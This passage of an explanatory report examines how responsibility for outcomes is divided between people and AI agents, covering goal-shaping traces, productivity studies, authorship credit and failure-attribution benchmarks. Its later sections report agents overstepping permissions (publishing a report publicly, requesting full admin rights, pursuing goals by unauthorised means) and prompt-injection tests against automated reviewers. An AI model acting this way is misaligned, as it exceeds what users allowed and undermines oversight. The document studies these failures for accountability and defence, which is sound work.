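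If the judge also lists "clean up unused storage" as a separate requirement, the manager gets another 5 and the agent's share falls to 28%. CoTrace's shares therefore depend on how finely the judge divides the requirements, just as the Shapley shares depended on how finely someone divided the contributors. The total also gives no extra weight to the requirement that led to the damage. If nobody had opened the lost volume for 90 days, the agent's rule matters far more to the customers than the target for the bill does.

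Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 logs of real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely shaped the overall objective, had more influence on sub-tasks, and had the most influence on individual requirements. In data analysis, they created more requirements than the users did. The models more often added technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness, while users tended to state broader goals.

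The low overall figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the details of carrying out a harmless goal can still cause damage. For example, "clean up unused storage" is a sensible instruction, but the result depends on what counts as unused.

Users often overlook these details. Ten people planned trips with an AI, rated their own and the AI's contributions, and then rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. They lowered the rating of their own part in the execution by an average of 1.8 points on a 5-point scale. Nine said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

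Nobody had a true figure to compare either rating with, so we can't conclude that the users had been wrong and that CoTrace corrected them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the scores on the screen may have shifted people's answers towards them. One participant objected that the tool gave no credit for the mental work of choosing between the AI's suggestions. This objection is fair, because choosing well can be most of the work.

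One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output for accuracy and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. Six of the nine wrong influence labels named the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirement, but the judge labelled the user as the main shaper. These errors understate the AI's part in the cases where people most need to know about it.

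Kim and colleagues also corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random. At 30%, three of their four main findings still held in every trial and the fourth held in 86% of them. However, random errors partly cancel out, unlike a consistent bias towards one party. The choice of judge also affects the results. The main judge was GPT-5.2, and two larger alternatives ranked users' shares of the shaping in much the same order. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, found about 2.7 times as many requirements and attributed 77% of them to the AI, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

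A deeper limit is that CoTrace's judge decides only whether an earlier action is related to a requirement. It does not apply a but-for test, which would check whether the requirement would have been missing without that action. The scores are still evidence about causes, but a user who asks for shorter paragraphs after reading the AI's draft may have wanted them all along.

### Why agents appear to decide less than chatbots

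Kim and colleagues found that chatbots shaped the goal more than autonomous agents did, even though agents do more by themselves. In academic writing, chatbots created 33.11% of the requirements and agents created 5.33%. The gap was wider in data analysis (47.03% and 5.56%) and narrower in planning (37.74% and 18.35%).

These figures come from two collections of logs with different users and tasks, and from older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A controlled simulation removed some of these differences. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro took turns as the assistant and as a simulated user, in two versions of the same environment. In the first version, the assistant could use its tools at any time, while in the second it had to send a message before each use. Assistants contributed directly to 24.5% of the requirements in the first version and 42.9% in the second.

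Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. Another explanation, which matters more for responsibility, is that CoTrace counts only goals stated in the conversation. If an agent decides for itself which volumes are unused and deletes them without mentioning its rule, there is no requirement for CoTrace to find. In the example above, the agent's share of the goal-shaping would fall from 38% to 0, although it made the same decision and destroyed the same records. Making the agent write a message first may reveal decisions it would otherwise have made silently, but it may also lead to new ones by giving the agent a chance to propose a plan. The simulation can't separate these effects.

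So a low score for an agent is weak evidence that the human made the decisions. An investigator would also have to examine the commands the agent ran and work out what choices they involved.

The human's behaviour changes the shares too. When Kim and colleagues encouraged the simulated user to give vague instructions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from about 31% to 70%. A real manager could likewise reduce their measured contribution by saying as little as possible about what they wanted, which would be a poor reason to hold them less accountable.

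### Comparing work done with and without AI

A trace records only what happened. Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the AI by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't.

The most convincing way to separate human and AI contributions is to assign the AI tool at random. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, analyses experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a random subset of their developers an early coding assistant, which suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%, though the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

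Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cover newer tools and far more people, but without random assignment. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

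The measured effect depended heavily on what they counted:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

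The headline comparison is between a 180% rise in coding, measured as usual by commits, and a 30% rise in releases. Only the coding figure includes agents that work without supervision. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, the rise in coding is 140%, still far larger than the rise in releases.

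Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. This part of the study has no matched comparison group, and we can't tell from the data which apps are bad and which are good but undiscovered.

People can cite lines of code to argue that AI did most of the work, or releases to argue that it did little, and both figures could be right. Before using either figure, they have to agree on what they are trying to explain, which for a customer is usually the finished product.

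Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling effects to the steps that humans still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their model combines the output of each stage with the human effort at the next, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. In a simple version where code C and human effort H start at 1 and have equal weights, output is

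Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, even unlimited code raises Y by only 26%. Cooper's comparison with a stew fits inputs that depend on each other this much.

If releases rise by 30% with AI, that figure does not measure the AI's share of the work. The AI may have done some of the work on releases that would have happened without it, and the 30% includes extra work that people did because they had the tool, such as starting a project they would otherwise have thought too large.

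An average effect can't show what AI contributed in an individual case. Suppose a team would have released ten products without AI and releases thirteen with it. The net gain is three of the thirteen, or 23%, but the comparison doesn't show which three. AI may also have helped with some products and delayed others. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. To find out whether AI was responsible for a particular product or deletion, a company still has to investigate what happened.

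### Who gets the credit?

People who agree about who contributed what may still disagree about credit. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner, who was a colleague for about half of them and an AI for the rest. The employees rated how much authorship credit the partner should get for various contributions, on a seven-point scale from none to sole authorship.

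People gave more credit for content than for form, and more for larger amounts of writing. They also gave the AI less credit than a colleague for most of the same contributions. These were the average verdicts:

| What the partner did | Credit for a colleague | Credit for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | Acknowledgement | None |
| Narrowed the scope | Secondary author | Acknowledgement |
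| Wrote an equal part of the text | Equal author | Secondary author |
| Wrote all of the text | Sole author | Primary author |

For adding new ideas, the difference between human and AI partners was too small to rule out chance, and both earned secondary authorship. An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked got more credit than one that wrote it on request.

The participants' comments help explain the difference. Some mentioned the effort a person puts into writing. Others pointed out that a human had to start the work, decide to publish it and answer questions about it afterwards. These are reasons for rewarding people, or for having someone to hold accountable, and they don't imply that the AI's words contributed less to the document. It would therefore be a mistake to read the ratings as estimates of causal responsibility. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the participants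 all worked for one company. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of how people judge their own image edits, likewise found that they did not treat the amount of activity as a direct measure of credit.

Academic publishers usually expect an author to contribute to the work and to take responsibility for it. The ACM, a computing society, requires a substantial intellectual contribution and full responsibility, according to rules that He and colleagues quote. When an AI makes the main contribution, the person who takes responsibility for the work may not have contributed substantially to it.

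In December 2026 Anthropic released a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the release credits the paper to a Claude model, while Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. On the same day Google DeepMind released two papers in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the company attributes both the initial discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a multi-agent system guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

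Other announcements have credited the human first. When the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

These descriptions may reflect real differences in how much the mathematicians did, different habits of giving credit, or what each company wanted to advertise. "Guidance" could mean choosing the problem and waiting, or supplying the idea that made the proof possible. Readers would need the record of the work to know which, though computer proof checkers can verify the proof itself no matter who found it.

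Credit can also belong to people outside the collaboration. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes the work to 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by other mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for such work. A method like CoTrace, which divides contributions between the parties to a conversation, cannot credit anyone outside that conversation whose ideas were used.

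### Judgements that nobody owns

Ye's main objection applies to even the best record of who contributed what. An AI can shape an evaluation or a decision that matters even though no person or institution is prepared to answer for it. Ye calls this an unowned judgement.

Peer review is the clearest example. Suppose a reviewer submits a criticism that a model wrote. Ye thinks this may be perfectly acceptable if the reviewer checked the criticism against the paper, agrees with it and can defend it. If the reviewer can't explain it, nobody vouches for a judgement that could get the paper rejected. In both cases, the trace may show only that the model wrote the criticism and the reviewer pasted it in.

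This position paper reports no new experiment, but Kim and colleagues provide some support for it. They asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and grade work by students who had used an AI. Both graders looked at the same logs and the same CoTrace analysis, and they described the students' use of AI in broadly similar ways, but one gave a student 0 while the other left that student's grade at 100. They disagreed about what the student was supposed to do alone, which they could not have learned from any log.

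Ye also warns that tracing can lead people to hide their use of AI. He cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms by Xiao and colleagues, who found that journalists widely used AI but were often reluctant to tell coworkers, because it might make them look lazy or careless. People who could lose credit because of a trace have a reason to work in a private tool that keeps no shared record. Ye therefore wants organisations to make honest disclosure safe and to identify the judgements that a person must be able to explain and defend. For a reviewer, these would include judgements about the paper's weaknesses and the final recommendation.

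Traces can still establish a good deal about who contributed what. *CreditMap* proposes a system for recording contributions to scientific work and compares several kinds of record using 250 questions about who did what. The full record was enough to answer 94% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% for a standard list of contributor roles and none for a yes-or-no statement about AI use. The test favours a record designed to hold such details, but investigators need those details.

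A trace can also count against a claim of ownership, even though it can't prove one. If a reviewer received a model's criticisms and submitted them ten seconds later, the reviewer probably didn't check them. In the cloud-storage case, the trace would show that the manager never saw a list of volumes, and so can't have judged that this one was safe to delete. To find out whether anyone else had judged it safe, the company would have to ask them to explain why it was.

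## Which agent or step made a team of AI agents fail?

A company may know which decisions the manager made but not which agent failed, because "the AI" can be several agents. In the cloud-storage case, one agent interpreted the request and a sub-agent sent the command. Larger teams can include agents that search, plan, write code and check each other's work. To prevent the next loss, the company has to know which of them to change. Engineers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step that made an AI system fail at a task. Reading traces by hand is slow, so most of the research is on getting language models to do it.

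### Which step counts as decisive?

The usual definition is the one that Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), together with a set of test cases called Who&When. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. As a formula:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

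(i*, t*) = the pair with Δ(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t

Here τ is the trace of the failed run, and τ′ is the trace after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t. Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

This resembles the but-for test, except that τ′ can differ from τ in more than one step. Zhang and colleagues leave everything before step t unchanged and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 2, and another independently invents a figure at step 6. If we correct step 2 and everything after it, no mistakes remain and the task succeeds. Taken literally, the formula therefore selects the earliest mistake, even when a later one would have ruined the result anyway. The experts who labelled the data sensibly looked for the most severe mistakes instead, but the rule is still biased towards early ones.

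Other researchers have tried to repair the definition. *HPFA* (2026) corrects one step and then lets the model generate the rest again, so the invented figure might come back. But it still treats later repairable steps as consequences of the first one, even though the invented figure had nothing to do with the date. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers failures that no single correction would prevent, and chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

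In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and they don't count it as inevitable while another agent still has the job of catching the error.

The two definitions can give different answers for the same trace. Suppose a team of agents handles the cloud-storage task like this:

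1. The supervisor tells the team to delete unused volumes, but only if they have a backup.
2. The search agent misreads a list and reports that the volume with the customer records has a backup.
3. The planner puts that volume on the deletion list.
4. The executor writes a script to delete everything on the list.
5. The checker, whose instructions are to confirm every backup, approves the script without looking.
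6. The executor runs the script, and the records are gone.

Correcting either step 2 or step 5 would have saved the records, so both steps are but-for causes of the loss. The two definitions give different answers on these same facts. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earlier mistake counts, so the search agent is responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker is responsible because the records were still recoverable until it failed to do its job.

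Now suppose the checker had been instructed to look only for programming errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a verifier shouldn't inherit responsibility for an error merely because it could have caught it, if nobody assigned it to check for that kind of error. Chen and colleagues' rule would then presumably select the search agent too. The answer depends partly on role-responsibility, so one line in the checker's instructions, probably written by a human, can change which agent is responsible even if every step in the trace is the same.

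Responsibility can also be a matter of degree. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart an agent many times from different points in a failed run and count how often it succeeds. If V is the chance of success from a given point, then

share of step t = (V before step t − V after step t) / V at the start

In a failed run, V ends at 0, so the shares add up to 1. A step that improves the agent's chances gets a negative share.

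Shen and colleagues developed this for single coding agents, but the arithmetic also works for a team. Suppose the team above normally has a 0.8 chance of success, and its checker catches three in four errors like the one at step 2. That error lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6, and the missed check lowers it from 0.6 to 0. The search agent's share is therefore 25% and the checker's is 75%. If the checker caught only one in four such errors, the error at step 2 would lower the chance to 0.2, and the shares would be reversed.

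So the worse the checker is, the smaller the share it gets for missing the error. This makes sense for Shen and colleagues' purpose, which is deciding where to restart a run. But anyone assigning responsibility has a reason to ask who chose such a poor checker.

### How accurate are the methods?

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People built one of the systems by hand, and an algorithm generated the others, each for a particular question. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run, and each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours on the work. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

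The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. They showed a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results in 2026 were much better. These are the percentages of Who&When logs in which each method found the exact step. The short logs, from the generated systems, average about 9 steps, and the long ones, from the hand-built system, average about 52.

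| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log in one prompt | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| GraphTracer, a model trained for attribution | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| CHIEF, which builds a causal graph | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA, which traces how errors spread | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| CoLFA, which follows handoffs between agents | 54.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simply asked | 52.4% | 35.7% |

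The figures down to EMFA come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Liao and colleagues developed EMFA and ran it on GPT-4o. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, gave their model the correct answer to each question, which Liao and colleagues did not. The last row is from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Zheng and colleagues' long logs averaged only 29 steps, so the comparison is rough. Still, asking a newer model directly seems to work about as well as an elaborate method built on an older one.

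How the model receives the log still matters. When Luo and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log in one prompt, it found the step that caused the failure in 39.7% of the short logs and 3.4% of the long ones. CoLFA starts from the final result and works back through the handoffs that led to it, then gives the model detailed records of those steps and a brief outline of the rest. With CoLFA, the same model found the step in 52.4% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones.

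Fuller traces also make attribution much more accurate. Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, developers couldn't reliably identify the source of the failure from such logs. A wrong answer might be the agent's own mistake, or a reasonable response to a bad instruction that the log leaves out. On TraceElephant's 220 failures, adding the missing inputs and information about the system raised accuracy at identifying the step from 17% to 30%, and the agent from 54% to 66%. Letting the method rerun the system from suspicious steps raised step accuracy to 33%.

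Dependency graphs help separate the origin of an error from its symptoms. Wang and colleagues' graph links an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. CHIEF, introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), then checks the inputs to each suspicious step. If a step received valid inputs and produced a wrong output, the error began there. If the inputs were already wrong, the search moves to earlier steps. In the storage example, this would clear the planner, which relied on a false report.

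EMFA traces errors through a similar graph and also looks for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without making progress. When Liao and colleagues turned off this check, accuracy on the short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

Most of these methods use a language model to predict from the log whether a correction would have made the task succeed, and nobody runs the corrected version to check. Many of the causal links in the graph are therefore untested predictions.

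Failures in very long traces are still hard to attribute. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose traces average 156 steps, CoLFA at best identified the exact step in 23.6% of cases, and 36.2% of its answers were within five steps of the right one. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied records with a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause early and leave the rest of the record unread. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for new evidence raised its score from 0.47 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On short traces, where the model had already read most of the evidence, the same instruction often led it to switch to a wrong answer.

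### High scores on artificial errors

Some papers report much higher accuracy for trained systems. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of the text traces in Who&When Pro. For that benchmark, researchers made agents fail by inserting an error at a chosen step, so they knew the right answer without asking experts. When the same method was retrained on TraceElephant's naturally occurring failures, it found the step in only 27.1% of them. *ReCast* (2026) reports 35.7% accuracy on one of TraceElephant's three systems, but only 27.0% on another.

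Inserted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied a text-game agent in Who&When Pro. Because of how the errors were inserted, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped right after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these traces scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points.

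*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that trained systems such as AgenTracer and StepFinder learn from labelled or artificially corrupted traces. Labelling real failures is expensive, which makes artificial ones an attractive substitute. But if a company chooses a tool trained on artificial errors, the tool could identify the wrong agent with high confidence after a real accident.

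Natural failures can have misleading patterns too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents. Most of the agents' failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing and handed the customer to a human. By convention, the label for such a failure goes on the step where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67–96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In the others, no action had made the goal unreachable. The agent had failed to do something that it could have done at many different points.

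Shen and colleagues used restarts to test attributions without relying on anyone's labels. They studied 47 failed runs of one coding agent, restarting it about 330 times per run, and asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models marked. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers identified the step with the largest fall, and 43 identified a step after the agent already had very little chance of success. A human engineer who labelled some of the same runs did only somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

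These results show that a plausible account of where a run went wrong can be a poor guide to where it could have been saved. Restarting the agent at the point the measurements suggested raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the models had marked did not help. The marked steps may still have contained mistakes, because the measure compares each action with what the agent usually does and so shows little or no fall for a mistake the agent makes almost every time.

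### Do experts agree?

All the accuracy figures based on expert labels depend on there being a right answer. MP-Bench, which In, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives reason to doubt that there is one. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

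Often the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Two experts can both read the log correctly and still disagree about where the team went wrong. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will count the decision to start by writing code as a mistake, while one who thinks either approach is fine will look for a mistake at a later step.

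The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated language models' abilities by marking reasonable answers as wrong. When they asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen, and the models' reasons resembled the experts'.

This argument is partly right, because if two good engineers would choose different steps, a model shouldn't be marked wrong for choosing either one. But allowing several attempts and several acceptable answers also makes it easier to score well, so not all of the improvement is evidence of better diagnosis. Disagreement among experts also can't explain why models did badly in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which compared the models' answers with what happened when the agent ran again.

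Other studies found more agreement. Before any discussion, TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a similar scale, three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) scored 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer programming tasks.

These figures are compatible with MP-Bench's. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one agent and one step under a shared definition, while MP-Bench's could mark as many steps as they liked and used their own idea of a correct run. People agree more when they have a rule to follow, which makes the rule usable but not necessarily right. In the storage example, experts using Zhang and colleagues' definition could unanimously blame the search agent, while experts using Chen and colleagues' could unanimously blame the checker.

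An investigator should therefore state the definition before naming the agent or step responsible, and say whether another reasonable definition would change the answer. MP-Bench's reporting helps here because it ranks steps by how many experts marked them and keeps each expert's reasons. The company can fix a step with some confidence if every expert marked it, but if the experts disagree, it may first have to decide how it wants its agents to work.

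### Applying the methods to people

Choosing between the search agent and the checker is like choosing whether to blame the person who made a mistake or the supervisor who signed it off. Suppose the check at step 5 had been the manager's approval. The search agent would still be responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but under Chen and colleagues' definition the manager would be responsible, provided that confirming the backups was the manager's job.

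Whether that job was fair hardly matters when the checker is software. If it can't confirm backups, an engineer gives it better tools or rewrites its instructions, and nobody has been wronged. But a person can object that they saw only the words "clean up unused storage" and had no way to confirm anything. Before anyone applied the definition to the manager, it would have to include Porter and colleagues' condition that a role must be achievable.

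The benchmarks also usually leave out the human user as a possible cause of failure. Who&When and TraceElephant attribute failures only to agents or other parts of the system. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works back from a user's complaint to the step that caused the problem, but it considers only the agent's own steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) began with 100 failures and removed 12 that the agent's behaviour had not caused. Removing them is sensible in a study of agents, but they might be the most interesting cases for studying what the people did.

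Some methods consider a wider range of causes. Raj and colleagues assign each fault to the model, the software around it, the environment, or the program that graded the result. Annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded whether each failure came from the agent or something else. For cases from GitHub, the agreement between two annotators on this question was 0.71.

*CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents already in use, may offer the most useful approach for determining human responsibility. Where possible, engineers replay a failure while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If different instructions would have prevented the failure, whoever wrote the instructions contributed to it, and the investigation moves from the AI to the deployer. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the case keeps a label for multiple or unknown causes,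 so nobody has to pick a single cause without evidence.

A failed task is also different from a harm. If a benchmark judged the storage task only by whether the bill had fallen, the run that destroyed the customer records would count as a success, with no failure to attribute. In principle this is easy to fix by setting Z to 1 whenever the records are lost. Destroying the only copy of something is even a favourable case for these methods. Most of the failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed had no decisive step, but here a replay could identify the command after which nobody could recover the records. It would not identify who decided to keep only one copy, because that decision isn't in the trace.

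## What changes when an agent works for hours or days with tools and memory?

The storage team finished in six steps, and a person could read its whole trace in a few minutes. Agents now take on much longer jobs. METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures this with a 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would take on tasks at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

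Time horizons describe how hard tasks are, and the agent may run for much less time, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out. The horizons are also rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Real work may also be harder than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

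Exactly how long an agent works matters little for attributing responsibility, because even in an hour it can take hundreds of steps, save notes, write programs that keep running and hand work to other agents.

### Means that nobody chose

An agent that chooses its own steps also chooses new ones whenever an attempt fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Neither person had asked for anything risky, and an automated check blocked both actions.

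The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models pursue goals by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested attempted to.

The instruction is still a but-for cause of whatever follows, because without it the agent would have done nothing. But it explains less of the particular harm as the run gets longer. Suppose each step carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful choice. The chance of at least one such choice is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand. Longer jobs therefore make it harder for a deployer to claim that they expected no harm at all, although under the strict view of foresight, anyone who could not predict the specific harm is still excused.

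### Code and memory that outlast the run

An agent can write a program that causes damage long after the agent has stopped. Suppose that in March, instead of deleting volumes itself, the agent writes a script that runs every night and deletes any volume nobody has opened for 90 days. The bill falls and the manager is pleased. In September a colleague moves the customer records to a separate volume for safekeeping and doesn't open it again, so the script deletes it in December.

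By then an ordinary program is applying a fixed rule, with no agent involved. The trace from March shows a successful job, and it can't include the colleague's decision, which came six months later. The loss depended on both the 90-day rule and the move, so both are but-for causes. The delay also gave other people a chance to prevent the loss. Whoever maintained the storage system had nine months to find the script, though they may never have learned that it existed.

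Some agents save notes and load them in later sessions, so what one person says can affect what the agent does for somebody else. Suppose an analyst tells an agent that storage volumes marked "old" are safe to delete, meaning only the ones in a test project. The agent saves the rule but leaves out the project's name. Three months later, a manager asks for a clean-up, and the agent follows its note and deletes a volume marked "old" that holds customer records.

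The analyst said something true and the manager made a reasonable request. The agent made the mistake when it turned a remark about one project into a general rule, in a session that didn't involve the manager. Any method that searches only the manager's session can trace the mistake no further back than the step where the agent loaded the note. To find the source, an investigator needs to know when the agent wrote the note, during whose session, and what that person said.

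Long runs can also lose information. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out the manager's warning about customer data, the agent carries on without it. Someone who reads only the later part of the trace would wrongly conclude that the manager never set a limit.

### Outside information and divided knowledge

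Agents read web pages, files and messages that their users never see. This material enters the model's input as text, just as the user's instructions do, and the model sometimes follows commands in it. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a page or file, which engineers call prompt injection. Honest mistakes in the material can also mislead the model. For example, an out-of-date help page might say that the storage provider keeps a copy of every deleted volume for 30 days.

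How much an attacker's text contributes depends on the safeguards around the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, a company called Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's own check. (OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published.)

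The gap between the two OpenAI figures suggests that the reviewer would stop roughly seven in ten of the attacks that succeed without it. If a real attack got through while the reviewer was off, the attacker caused the harm, and whoever left the reviewer off probably did too. But that person may deserve far less blame than the attacker, who meant to do harm.

Sub-agents create another problem, because the agent that acts may lack information that would have stopped it. A supervising agent typically sends a short brief and gets back a short report. Suppose the supervisor has read that the customer records are on volume 7, and it tells a sub-agent to delete every volume not connected to a running computer. The sub-agent finds that volume 7 is not connected and deletes it. Neither agent knew both that volume 7 held the records and that it was unconnected.

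If we assess these agents separately, using formulas based on what each one believed, both get low scores. The sub-agent had no reason to think the volume mattered, and the supervisor had no reason to think the volume fitted the brief. If we count them as one agent, that agent had all the information it needed to avoid the loss. So how we divide the AI changes what information we attribute to it, just as it changed the manager's Shapley share. Neither assessment identifies what the company should fix. To find that, the company should look at the rules for what a brief must contain, which the developer or the deployer usually sets.

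### Why one rerun proves little

An investigator who suspects the manager's instruction can rerun the agent with a better one to see what would have happened. A single rerun can mislead, because the same agent often acts differently even when nobody changes anything. Models choose their words partly at random, and websites and other services respond differently from one day to the next. Testers therefore repeat their tests. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR ran each model about eight times on each task and estimated a probability of success.

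Suppose the agent destroys the records in 30% of runs with the original instruction. An investigator adds the words "delete nothing that has no backup", runs the agent once, and the records survive. This single run does not show that the limit would have saved them, because the records survive in 70% of runs without it.

A better test repeats both versions. Imagine that the company builds a copy of its storage system and has the agent do the job 40 times with the original instruction and 40 times with the explicit limit. The agent destroys the records in 12 of the first 40 runs and 4 of the second. (The original accident doesn't count as one of the 40, because the company is studying that run only because it went wrong.)

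The rates are 0.30 and 0.10, a difference of 0.20. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 40) ≈ 0.087

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.37. The limit probably helps, but the company can't tell from 80 runs whether it helps a little or a great deal.

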